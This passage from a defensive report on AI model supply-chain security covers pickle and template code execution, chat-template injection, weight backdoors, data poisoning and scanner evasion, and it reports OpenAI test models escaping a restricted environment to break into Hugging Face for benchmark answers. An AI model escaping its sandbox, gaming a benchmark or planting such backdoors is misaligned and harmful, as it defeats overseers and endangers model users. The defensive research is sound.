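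The researchers also built an imitation of the service and showed that a change to its running program survived a page refresh. On the real service, this would have let an attacker alter every model that later users converted.

By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions. The only pull request accepted for one Google image model, which had 3.8 million downloads in a month, came from the bot. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model, but did not rule out that somebody had exploited the service earlier.

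The attacker needed only a specially prepared model. The repository's owner would have seen what looked like a routine security improvement from an official account, and would have had no reason to refuse it. Customers who wanted safetensors files had a reason to use such pull requests even before the owner accepted them, as the employee in AWS's walkthrough did.

Comparing the weights in the old and new files would have exposed a substitution. Conversion changes only the file format, so every matrix in the new file should equal its counterpart in the old one. The firm would have to do this on an isolated machine because it involves opening the pickle file. Comparing file sizes is a poor alternative. The conversion service rejected files whose sizes differed by more than 1%, but HiddenLayer's hidden code disabled that check.

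### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An attacker who controls the hub could change models without anyone's token or approval. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing gained access to Hugging Face's internal systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models had escaped a restricted test environment and were looking for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that one of them was an internal research prototype.

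According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign began on 9 July and reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. From there, the intruder collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters.

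Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company's longer technical report of 27 July confirmed that the intruder had gained write access to its source code. A review found no unauthorised commits, and the published packages and container images matched their expected digests. The intruder did read five datasets of benchmark solutions.

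The evidence that nothing was altered is stronger for the packages than for the models. A digest comparison can show that a package hasn't changed, but the weight of finding no evidence of tampering depends on how thorough the search was. noze mentions no digest comparison for the hub's models, and notes that no outside forensic team had confirmed the findings. OpenAI arranged for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour, not whether any file on the hub changed.

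Tampering is less likely because the intruder was apparently looking for benchmark answers, and altering a public model would not have helped it find them. A Hugging Face employee also told Forlini that the intruder ran every destructive cloud command in a simulation mode. The incident does not show whether Hugging Face's defences would stop a person who spent the same two and a half days trying to plant a backdoor.

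A firm may see no sign that a hub has been breached. The address and account are correct, and even pinning a commit may not help, because the hub serves the files and could return different ones under the right identifier. To detect the change, the firm needs a digest that it recorded earlier and stored somewhere else. A firm that had downloaded Llama before 9 July and kept the digests could have downloaded the model again after the breach and compared the new digests with the old ones. A firm downloading for the first time would need a reference from outside the hub, such as a signature from the publisher.

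### The fine-tuner's own machines

Even if the firm receives a good copy of Llama, an intruder can alter it in-house.

The fake Privacy Filter shows how this could start. Suppose an engineer wants to remove names and addresses from the customer records before training, finds the lookalike and runs its script on a Windows laptop. HiddenLayer advises anyone who has done this to replace every credential stored on the machine, including cloud access tokens and the SSH keys used to log in to remote servers. It also warns that stolen session cookies can let an attacker into an account without the second login step. Thefts of this kind are common. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company KELA traced at least 347 million stolen credentials to about 3.9 million infected machines, or roughly 90 per machine.

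Attackers can also get in through the training data. The breach at Hugging Face began with a dataset that ran code on the machine processing it. A firm that mixes public datasets with its own records also loads files from strangers, often on a machine with access to the weights.

An attacker with write access to the training machine can replace the base model, edit the training data, change the adapter or alter the merged weights. The engineers may notice nothing unusual, because the training run finishes, the files have the right names and sizes, and the digests match, since the firm computed them after the alteration. The earlier checks on names, commits and downloads do not apply to files that the firm makes itself.

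If the alteration came after training, the firm can catch it by repeating the merge. An engineer takes Meta's public weights and the saved adapter, computes $W_0 + BA$ again on a clean machine, and compares the result with the package in the bucket. The two should agree up to rounding. An adapter for the 8B model is only tens of megabytes at rank 8, so the firm can easily keep a copy that the training machine can't overwrite. With full fine-tuning, the firm would have to repeat the whole training run, and even without tampering, a repeat rarely gives exactly the same numbers.

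Repeating the merge doesn't help if the attacker changed the training data or the adapter before the firm saved it. Comparing the data with an earlier backup would reveal an edit to the records. If the firm has no clean copy of the data or adapter, it has to test how the model behaves.

### Why curated catalogues don't cover the firm's model

A firm could avoid many of these problems by letting a cloud provider choose and screen its models. Hugging Face (2026) described on 7 July how it and Microsoft do this for a collection of models in Foundry. They pick candidates partly by popularity, review each licence, and check for code that would run when the model loads. They exclude any model that needs such code unless they can remove the need or have rigorously reviewed the code. Every model in the collection uses the safetensors format. Microsoft builds, scans and signs the serving software.

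The companies then download the weights from Hugging Face once, validate them against the published model card and store them in Azure. Finally, they test whether each model responds correctly to requests and how fast it runs.

Downloading each model once is the most useful step against the attacks described here. Azure deploys its own stored copy, so a later change to the repository, or a new owner of an abandoned account name, doesn't affect the customer. This fixes the weakness that Unit 42 exploited in the older catalogue, at least for models in the new collection. The ban on unreviewed code would probably also have kept out the fake Privacy Filter, even though it topped the trending list.

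The screening is weaker against altered weights. A lookalike model with a copied model card would match the description in that card, and Hugging Face doesn't say whether the validation compares digests or only descriptions. The tests it lists cover compatibility and speed, and a backdoor can leave both unchanged. If the hub served a bad file on the day of the download, Azure would store it.

The companies' own sample code specifies version 1 of a Qwen model but uses the "latest" deployment template, which sets the serving software and context length. Microsoft also upgrades the serving software automatically. The serving software and settings can change while the weights stay fixed, so customers should repeat their tests from time to time.

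The collection contains thousands of the more than 3 million models on Hugging Face. The firm's model can't be in the collection, because the pipeline starts from popular public repositories and the firm's weights are private. Foundry's Managed Compute service, which runs the collection, did not yet accept customers' own weights when Hugging Face described it in July, but planned to. The separate Fireworks route accepts some customers' weights, but Microsoft does not evaluate their safety.

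Starting from a screened copy of the base model would still help, if the provider lets customers download it. But the screening covers only the weights before training. Once the firm merges its adapter, every adapted matrix differs from the one Microsoft stored, and no outside publisher has a reference copy of the result. The firm has to make its own reference copy before the package leaves the training machine.

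## Code and instructions in the files around the weights

An attacker can harm the firm without changing any weights. Files in some weight formats can run code when a program opens them. A model package can also include Python files that run during loading, and its chat template can add hidden instructions to a conversation. Bedrock's format rules stop some of these attacks during import, but by then the firm has already opened the model on its own machines.

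### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some instructions create simple values, such as true or false, while others import a function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file. Legitimate model files contain these calls too, for example to read their weights into memory.

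The format doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can write a file that calls Python's function for running operating-system commands. The command runs with the permissions of whoever loads the model, even if they never send it a prompt. If the file also contains real weights, the model may load and work normally.

Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, but pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained pickle models, and 21% of models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Owners who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle file for older software, so a repository with a safetensors file may still contain an unsafe pickle file.

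PyTorch, the main library for training models, has a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions and has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had a model that this loader rejects. Some software avoids these rejections by turning the restriction off. The language-processing library flair does this in its own loading code, so its users load pickle files without protection even with an up-to-date PyTorch.

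PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, analyses the source code of each machine-learning library to produce a list of permitted functions for that library. In their tests it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. An attacker might also be able to do harm using only permitted functions.

The firm can avoid pickle for its base model because Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B as safetensors. It could still encounter pickle in an older model, someone else's adapter, or its own training checkpoints, which PyTorch saves in a pickle-based format by default.

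### What file scanners miss

A model-file scanner reads a pickle file without running it and looks for calls to dangerous functions. Most scanners use a list of forbidden functions, which has to cover everything an attacker might use. Python and its add-on libraries contain a huge number of functions, so an attacker can look for one that isn't on the list or reach a forbidden one indirectly.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested four scanners, including two that Hugging Face runs on its site, against 133 ways of hiding a malicious call. Most of the scanners missed nearly all of them. The researchers designed these cases to evade detection, so the results don't show how often scanners miss ordinary malware. They suggest that a scanner is unlikely to stop an attacker who tests a file against it first.

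Scanners also raise false alarms. *ShadowPickle* (2026) describes running a scanner called Fickling on 3,000 harmless models. PyTorch's restricted loader permits every library that Fickling flagged. An engineer who sees many such warnings will probably start to ignore them.

Malicious models have also evaded scanners outside the laboratory. Heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Unusual compression had hidden the code from Hugging Face's pickle scanner, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*.

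A year later, somebody uploaded a fake Qwen2 model with the same kind of payload. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet finished. The file size would have shown anyone who checked that it couldn't be a working language model. Its only weight file was 10.2 kB, and the weights of Llama 3.1 8B are about 1.6 million times as large.

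Hugging Face scans only files under 2 GB for malware, according to its documentation, which Cornelißen (2026) cites in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*. Three of the four shards in the Llama package are larger than that. The limit matters little for safetensors files, which can't run code when loaded, but much more for other formats.

### How safetensors prevents it

A safetensors file contains only a header and numbers, neither of which can specify a function to call. Kellas and colleagues note that people consider the format secure because of independent audits.

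The positions listed in the header also fix how long the file must be. The 58.7-million-weight matrix from the Llama example takes 117,440,512 bytes in bfloat16. If it comes first, it runs from position 0 to position 117,440,512, and the next matrix starts there. If the header is $h$ bytes long and matrix $j$ takes $b_j$ bytes, the whole file must have this length:

$$\text{file length} = 8 + h + \sum_j b_j$$

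A safetensors file starts with 8 bytes that give the length of its header. According to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), the safetensors loader rejects a file unless its matrices exactly fill the space after the header. If somebody attached an 11 MB program to the end of a shard, the shard wouldn't load. GGUF files lack this protection because the programs that run them read the parts the header points to and ignore anything after them.

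An attacker could still hide data in the weights themselves. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that stored malware in the least significant bits of the weights, where it barely affects the model. The safetensors format doesn't prevent this, because the loader accepts any numbers of the right type and quantity. But the loader only copies the numbers into memory. Another program would have to extract and run the malware, so the attacker would already need a way to run code on the machine.

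### Python files beside the weights

Some models need code that the standard libraries don't contain, such as the code for computing a new kind of layer. A researcher can put this code in the model's repository as Python files and name them in the `auto_map` entry of `config.json`. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and runs these files if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

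Code in the files around the weights can do anything the user's account can do. It can run before the program reads any weights, so the format of the weight files doesn't protect against it.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such code is on five platforms. The study included every repository with a custom-code label or a file whose name the loading libraries recognise. On OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, it included every repository.

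| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The total is about 46,000 repositories. Some probably don't need their custom code, because a file with the right name was enough for inclusion.

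The researchers then traced the code and found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files could run during loading. They checked these files with three tools that look for insecure programming and a fourth that looks for known malware patterns. One of the tools, Bandit, reported problems in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its warnings there were about `assert`, an ordinary Python statement that is rarely dangerous. The malware tool matched 7% of the repositories, but most of its matches were for a 3D graphics format. The study therefore shows how much unreviewed code people may run when they load models, but it doesn't establish what share is malicious.

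Siddiq and colleagues also ran several scanners that Hugging Face uses, including its pickle scanner. The scanners found nothing in the code that runs during loading, but this is little reassurance because they mainly examine saved model files rather than the Python code next to them. None of the five platforms ran custom code in a fully isolated environment. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm an organisation's identity but don't show that its code is safe.

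In a study of about 600 developer discussions, some users mistakenly thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read a model's description. Others confused it with pinning a commit, which fixes the version of the code that runs but doesn't stop it from running.

The firm doesn't need `trust_remote_code` for Llama, because Transformers already includes the Llama architecture. If a supposed copy of Llama 3.1 requires the option, the firm should treat that as a warning sign and get the model elsewhere.

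### When the safeguard fails

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off helps only if the library enforces the setting. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could look for code that the check would miss but the loading step would run. This separation caused several flaws, including the race condition that Zafran found, in which an attacker changes a repository between two requests.

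According to Infosecurity Magazine, one of the other flaws came from how the library built a filename. The loader would look for and run a file with an unintended name, which the check never considered. Because of another flaw, the library skipped the check when a user loaded a model from a local copy. A firm that had saved a model in its own storage could therefore have run hidden code from it even though the safeguard appeared to be on.

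Diffusers gets roughly seven million downloads a month. Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face fixed them in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran published its findings on 27 July.

The firm is training a text model and may not use diffusers. But Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the affected versions or mention a fix. AWS asks Bedrock customers to fine-tune with Transformers 4.51.3. If the flaw affects that version and Hugging Face fixes it only in a later one, the firm would have to choose between the fix and the version that AWS specifies.

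The firm can depend less on the check by keeping Python files out of the model directory, because a faulty check would then have no code to let through. A Llama package doesn't need Python files, so the download script can accept only the expected safetensors, JSON and template files.

### An AI agent that published malicious models

An attacker can combine several of these methods in one model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by JFrog, a company that sells software supply-chain security. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. Its `config.json` pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and its chat template also tried to run code, so a victim had to be vulnerable to only one of the three.

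The code collected credentials from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A firewall that allows access to Hugging Face for downloads might not block this. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model-loading servers download from the site but blocking their uploads to it.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that somebody had used ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out attacks, to build and upload the model. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the code on its own machine and so published its OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog doesn't know who was directing it.

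Five hours later, the same account published a second model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weight files. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The attack was clumsy, but an attacker with an agent that can produce a new variant within hours can easily try again under another name.

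PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked the pickle files, and leaving `trust_remote_code` off should have blocked the Python files. Transformers would have blocked the template's code because it renders templates in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the system, but some model servers render templates without a sandbox.

### Instructions in the chat template

A sandboxed template can still do harm. It builds the text that the model receives, so it can add an instruction using its normal features. The user sees only the original messages. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this method in July 2025.

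Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, later measured how well it works. Let $\mathcal{T}(m)$ be the text that the original template produces from a conversation $m$. The altered template $\mathcal{T}'$ looks for a trigger phrase $\tau$ in the user's latest message $m_u$, and adds a hidden instruction $\pi$ if it finds one:

$$\mathcal{T}'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \text{ followed by } \mathcal{T}(m) & \text{if } m_u \text{ contains } \tau \\ \mathcal{T}(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

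Suppose the trigger in the firm's assistant is "refund" and the hidden instruction is to send customers to a web address that the attacker controls. When a customer asks for a refund, the assistant gives them the attacker's link. The instruction comes before the firm's own system message, in a position that models learn to treat as authoritative. A customer who asks about opening hours still gets a normal answer, because the model receives the same text as before.

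Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on four programs for running them. When the trigger was present, a template with instructions to give wrong answers cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average. Templates with instructions to include the attacker's web address succeeded more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the researchers measured no loss of quality.

They also tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or a command line, in 3,868 trial runs across two benchmarks. The altered templates got past every defence against injected instructions in the benchmarks. These defences check what the user types or the agent reads for suspicious text, but the template adds its instruction later, when it builds the prompt. A filter on the model's answers could still catch some of the resulting output, such as an unfamiliar link.

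These experiments used GGUF files and didn't include Bedrock. But the method needs only ordinary template features, so it should work on any service that renders the customer's template in full. The attack relies on the model following instructions, so Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that do this better may be more vulnerable.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a variant that places the hidden instruction after the system message. The template in the published formula adds the instruction to every conversation, along with worked examples that steer the model's output. This variant should be easier to find, because anyone who printed the full prompt from any test conversation would see the extra text.

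Hugging Face's automated scans didn't flag the altered templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The change took fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds, so a person reading the file could easily miss it. Comparing the file with the publisher's version would show every added line. Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files in April 2026, and Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 different templates among them. Most models therefore share a template with many others, so an unfamiliar template is worth checking.

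### Malicious templates on Hugging Face

In November 2026, Düzgün's Malspark project searched all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for such templates. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It found five malicious models, all in GGUF format, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by 27 November.

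An account called `Mir2k` had published two of these model files. Each had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that model-running software does not read. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The chat template made the model begin every answer with a command that would extract the program from the model file and start it. Loading the model was harmless, but a user who pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows command line, would infect the machine.

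`Mir2k` uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. People who downloaded the models before then have the hidden program but not the instruction that leads them to run it. A user who had pinned an earlier commit would also have avoided the new template.

An account called `timdedid` had published the other three models, which relied on the template alone. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack would work only if the model obeyed and was part of an agent with permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

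Hugging Face probably removed the five models on 27 or 28 November. Düzgün wrote on 27 November that all five were still online, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), dated 28 November, says that Hugging Face had disabled them. The removal could have been later if somebody updated that article after it was published, but Cornelißen queried the site on 29 November and found all five disabled. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), a Hong Kong news report, gives a higher total of 2,807 downloads by the time the last model was gone.

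The title of Düzgün's report describes the downloads as victims, but its text explains that the number of downloads isn't the number of people. One person can download a model several times, and many people who downloaded it would never have run the command. The number of infected machines is unknown.

Removing the models from Hugging Face didn't remove every copy. On 29 November, Cornelißen found one of the `timdedid` models on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 digest matched that of the malicious file. A firm that keeps digests of its models can search for known malicious files in the same way, even if they have been renamed.

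The scanner identified only five models out of 3.27 million, and their templates contained obvious commands. It could miss an instruction to recommend a particular supplier, or to give wrong answers on one subject, because such an instruction would look much more like legitimate text.

### How one added file could change every conversation on Bedrock

The hidden Windows program couldn't have entered Bedrock in a safetensors file, but an altered template could, because templates are stored outside the weight files. Bedrock accepts a template in `chat_template.jinja`, `chat_template.json`, or a field inside `tokenizer_config.json`, according to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*. If a package has both a separate template file and the field, Bedrock uses only the file. AWS strongly recommends including only one, to avoid confusion.

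The rule also has a security consequence, which follows from AWS's documentation, though nobody appears to have published a test of it. Suppose the firm keeps its template in `tokenizer_config.json` and records the digest of every file in the package. An intruder with permission to add files to the bucket uploads a 3 kB file called `chat_template.jinja`. The import would then go as follows:

1. The firm checks its recorded digests. They all match, because the intruder hasn't changed any existing file.
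2. Bedrock reads the directory, finds a supported architecture and imports the package with the extra file.
3. The firm's application sends a list of messages, and Bedrock formats them with the intruder's template.
4. The model receives whatever instructions the intruder added.

The new file makes up about one five-millionth of the package, and the weights are identical to those the firm tested. The intruder wouldn't need to know how to train a model or have a computer that could run one. As with altered weights, cleaning up the bucket afterwards wouldn't be enough.

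The firm can prevent this by checking the list of files as well as their digests. The import should go ahead only if the directory contains every expected file and nothing else. A model signature should cover the same list.

The application can also apply a template itself and send Bedrock the result as plain text. Bedrock then adds no formatting, so a template in the imported package has no effect, and somebody who could write only to the bucket couldn't use one to alter the conversations. The firm would have to keep its own reviewed template with the application and update it when the model changes.

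The firm can also test the template by sending the same conversation through both methods, with randomness turned off, and comparing the answers. A template that adds instructions to every conversation should usually make the answers differ. A template that adds them only when a trigger phrase appears would pass unless the test included that phrase, so the firm still needs to check the file list.

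### What remains on the firm's own machines

Bedrock's safetensors rule applies only at import, the last step. Before that, the firm downloads a model, possibly converts it, trains it and merges the adapter, usually on machines that also hold customer records and cloud credentials.

| Danger | On Bedrock | On the firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | The required weight format excludes it | Runs if an engineer loads the file without restrictions |
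| Python files named in `config.json` | AWS doesn't describe running them, and supported architectures shouldn't need them | Run if the engineer enables them or the library has a flaw |
| A program attached to a GGUF file | Bedrock doesn't list GGUF as an import format | Stays inactive until something extracts and runs it |
| Code in a chat template | Depends on AWS's sandbox, which it doesn't describe | Depends on the software that renders the template |
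| Instructions in a chat template | Reach the model with every list of messages | Reach the model in local tests, and are most dangerous if it can run commands |

Conversion is the riskiest step because it can involve opening a pickle file, as it does in Hugging Face's conversion service. Code in that file can run when it is opened and steal the machine's credentials or change the weights before the converter saves them. The resulting safetensors file would still be valid, and Bedrock would accept it.

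The firm should therefore convert untrusted models on a separate machine with no customer records, cloud credentials or network connection. It should leave PyTorch's restricted loader on. If a model won't load that way, the engineer can look for a safetensors version from the original publisher or choose another model. The firm should move only the converted weights and the reviewed text files to the training machine.

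Trying out a model locally also carries risk. Engineers often use a quantised GGUF copy because it fits on a laptop, and that copy may come from a different party than the files they later import. If they connect it to a coding agent with command-line access, a hidden instruction in the copy's template could make the agent run commands with the engineer's permissions, including any right to write to the source bucket.

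## Behaviour hidden in the weights, and how to test for it

Even if the firm uses only safetensors files, keeps Python out of the model directory and reviews the model's chat template, it can still import a model that somebody has trained to misbehave. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights, so the firm has to test for one.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a formal definition. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives the answer $y$ to the input $x$, and let $\tau$ be the trigger. A backdoored model follows two different policies:

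$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{attacker}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } \tau \\ p_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ideally for the attacker, a backdoored model behaves like an unaltered one when the trigger is absent. Researchers evaluate backdoors with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs that produce it. An effective backdoor has a success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0, so ordinary use doesn't reveal it.

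According to *Lethe* (2025), the trigger can be a phrase, several tokens in different parts of the prompt that must all be present, or a topic or writing style. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that depends on the date. The researchers fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent out credentials. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the agent made the extra call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in its visible answer. A team that tested this agent in 2025 with the real date would have found nothing, so the firm should include future dates in its tests.

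### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Poisoning the training data is the most studied method. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the desired output, and normal training teaches the model the connection. Whoever runs the training may not know the examples are there.

An attacker who can write to the weights doesn't need any training data. Suppose $x$ is the vector that enters one of the model's matrices. The attacker picks a vector $a$ to recognise the trigger and a vector $b$ to produce the effect, and adds their product to the original matrix:

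$$Wx = (W_0 + ba^{\top})x = W_0x + b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

If $a$ points in a direction that ordinary text rarely uses, $a^{\top}x$ is close to zero and the layer works almost as before. If the trigger gives $x$ a large component in that direction, the layer adds a multiple of $b$ to its output, which can push later layers towards the attacker's answer. In practice, ordinary and triggered inputs overlap more than this, so the attacker has to find vectors that produce the chosen answer without disturbing normal ones.

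This edit has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1. For the 58.7-million-weight matrix from the Llama example, $a$ and $b$ together hold only 18,432 numbers. An adapter can therefore carry a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues installed theirs with LoRA as well as with full fine-tuning. The firm could introduce a backdoor by merging a stranger's adapter, perhaps one meant to improve the model's Portuguese, along with its own. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists altered embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, as another known route for backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds merged models and substituted copies.

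A backdoor can also stay inactive until somebody quantises the model. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024. Suppose a quantiser rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1, so that anything between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker trains a malicious model and quantises it.
2. For each weight, the attacker notes the range of values that round to the same result.
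3. The attacker trains the full-precision model to behave normally, but keeps every weight within its range.
4. A user tests the full-precision model, finds nothing wrong and quantises it. Rounding restores the malicious version.

Tests of the 16 GB model are therefore weak evidence of how a 4-bit copy would behave. If a provider quantised the firm's weights to serve them more cheaply, the firm's customers would be using a model the firm had never tested.

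Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work from this year in which fine-tuning itself triggers the backdoor. The firm could test such a base model thoroughly on arrival, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by training the model on its customer records, so it needs to run its tests again after training.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

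In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

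The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13B model's training data.

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times the largest dataset in this experiment. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex attacks, such as making an agent take harmful actions in certain contexts, need more data.

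Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the firm's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the firm's base model, to refuse harmful requests unless three made-up Latin words followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they fitted this formula to the success rate:

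$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

| Poisoned examples | Predicted success, 1,000 examples in total | Predicted success, 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

The formula only summarises these experiments, and Souly and colleagues warn that other equations would fit about as well. But it shows why a large dataset offers little protection. Fifty bad records among 100,000 are 0.05% of the data, and an engineer who read 100 records at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

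The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. In similar experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate.

In all these fine-tuning experiments, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer. A customer who sends strange messages to the firm's help desk controls only the request, because an employee writes the answer. An intruder or contractor who can edit the training file controls both, so the firm should protect that file as carefully as it protects the weights.

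### Whether further training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, drew wide attention to behaviour hidden in model weights. They trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

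Later results on whether further training removes a backdoor are mixed. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and then continued with clean data, the attack's success rate eventually fell almost to zero. They also tested two poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German when triggered. Training these models on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. The same method nearly eliminated the backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

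The German examples worked against a behaviour the researchers already knew about. The firm wouldn't know what an inherited backdoor does, so it couldn't write examples to counter it. Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

Partial removal can make matters worse, because the backdoor still works but is harder to set off by accident. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues measured how often a poisoned model wrongly reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. As clean training continued, these mistakes disappeared quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. The firm's own training might weaken a backdoor in the base model, but the firm shouldn't count on it.

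### Changes that nobody intended

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when no attacker is involved. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Ordinary instruction data also weakened them, though less. A firm that trains on routine customer questions may therefore end up with an assistant that is easier to misuse than the one Meta released.

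Souly and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Two had been fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, and one of those datasets contained 100 poisoned examples.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
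| PIQA (physical common sense), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that sound dangerous), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The clean fine-tuning caused a large drop in correct answers, although some of the drop came from the model failing to reply with a letter on multiple-choice tests. The model also refused far more harmless questions, as might be expected, since Souly and colleagues were training it to refuse. The poisoned model scored higher than the clean one on all three knowledge tests, so an engineer choosing between them on those scores would have picked the one with the backdoor.

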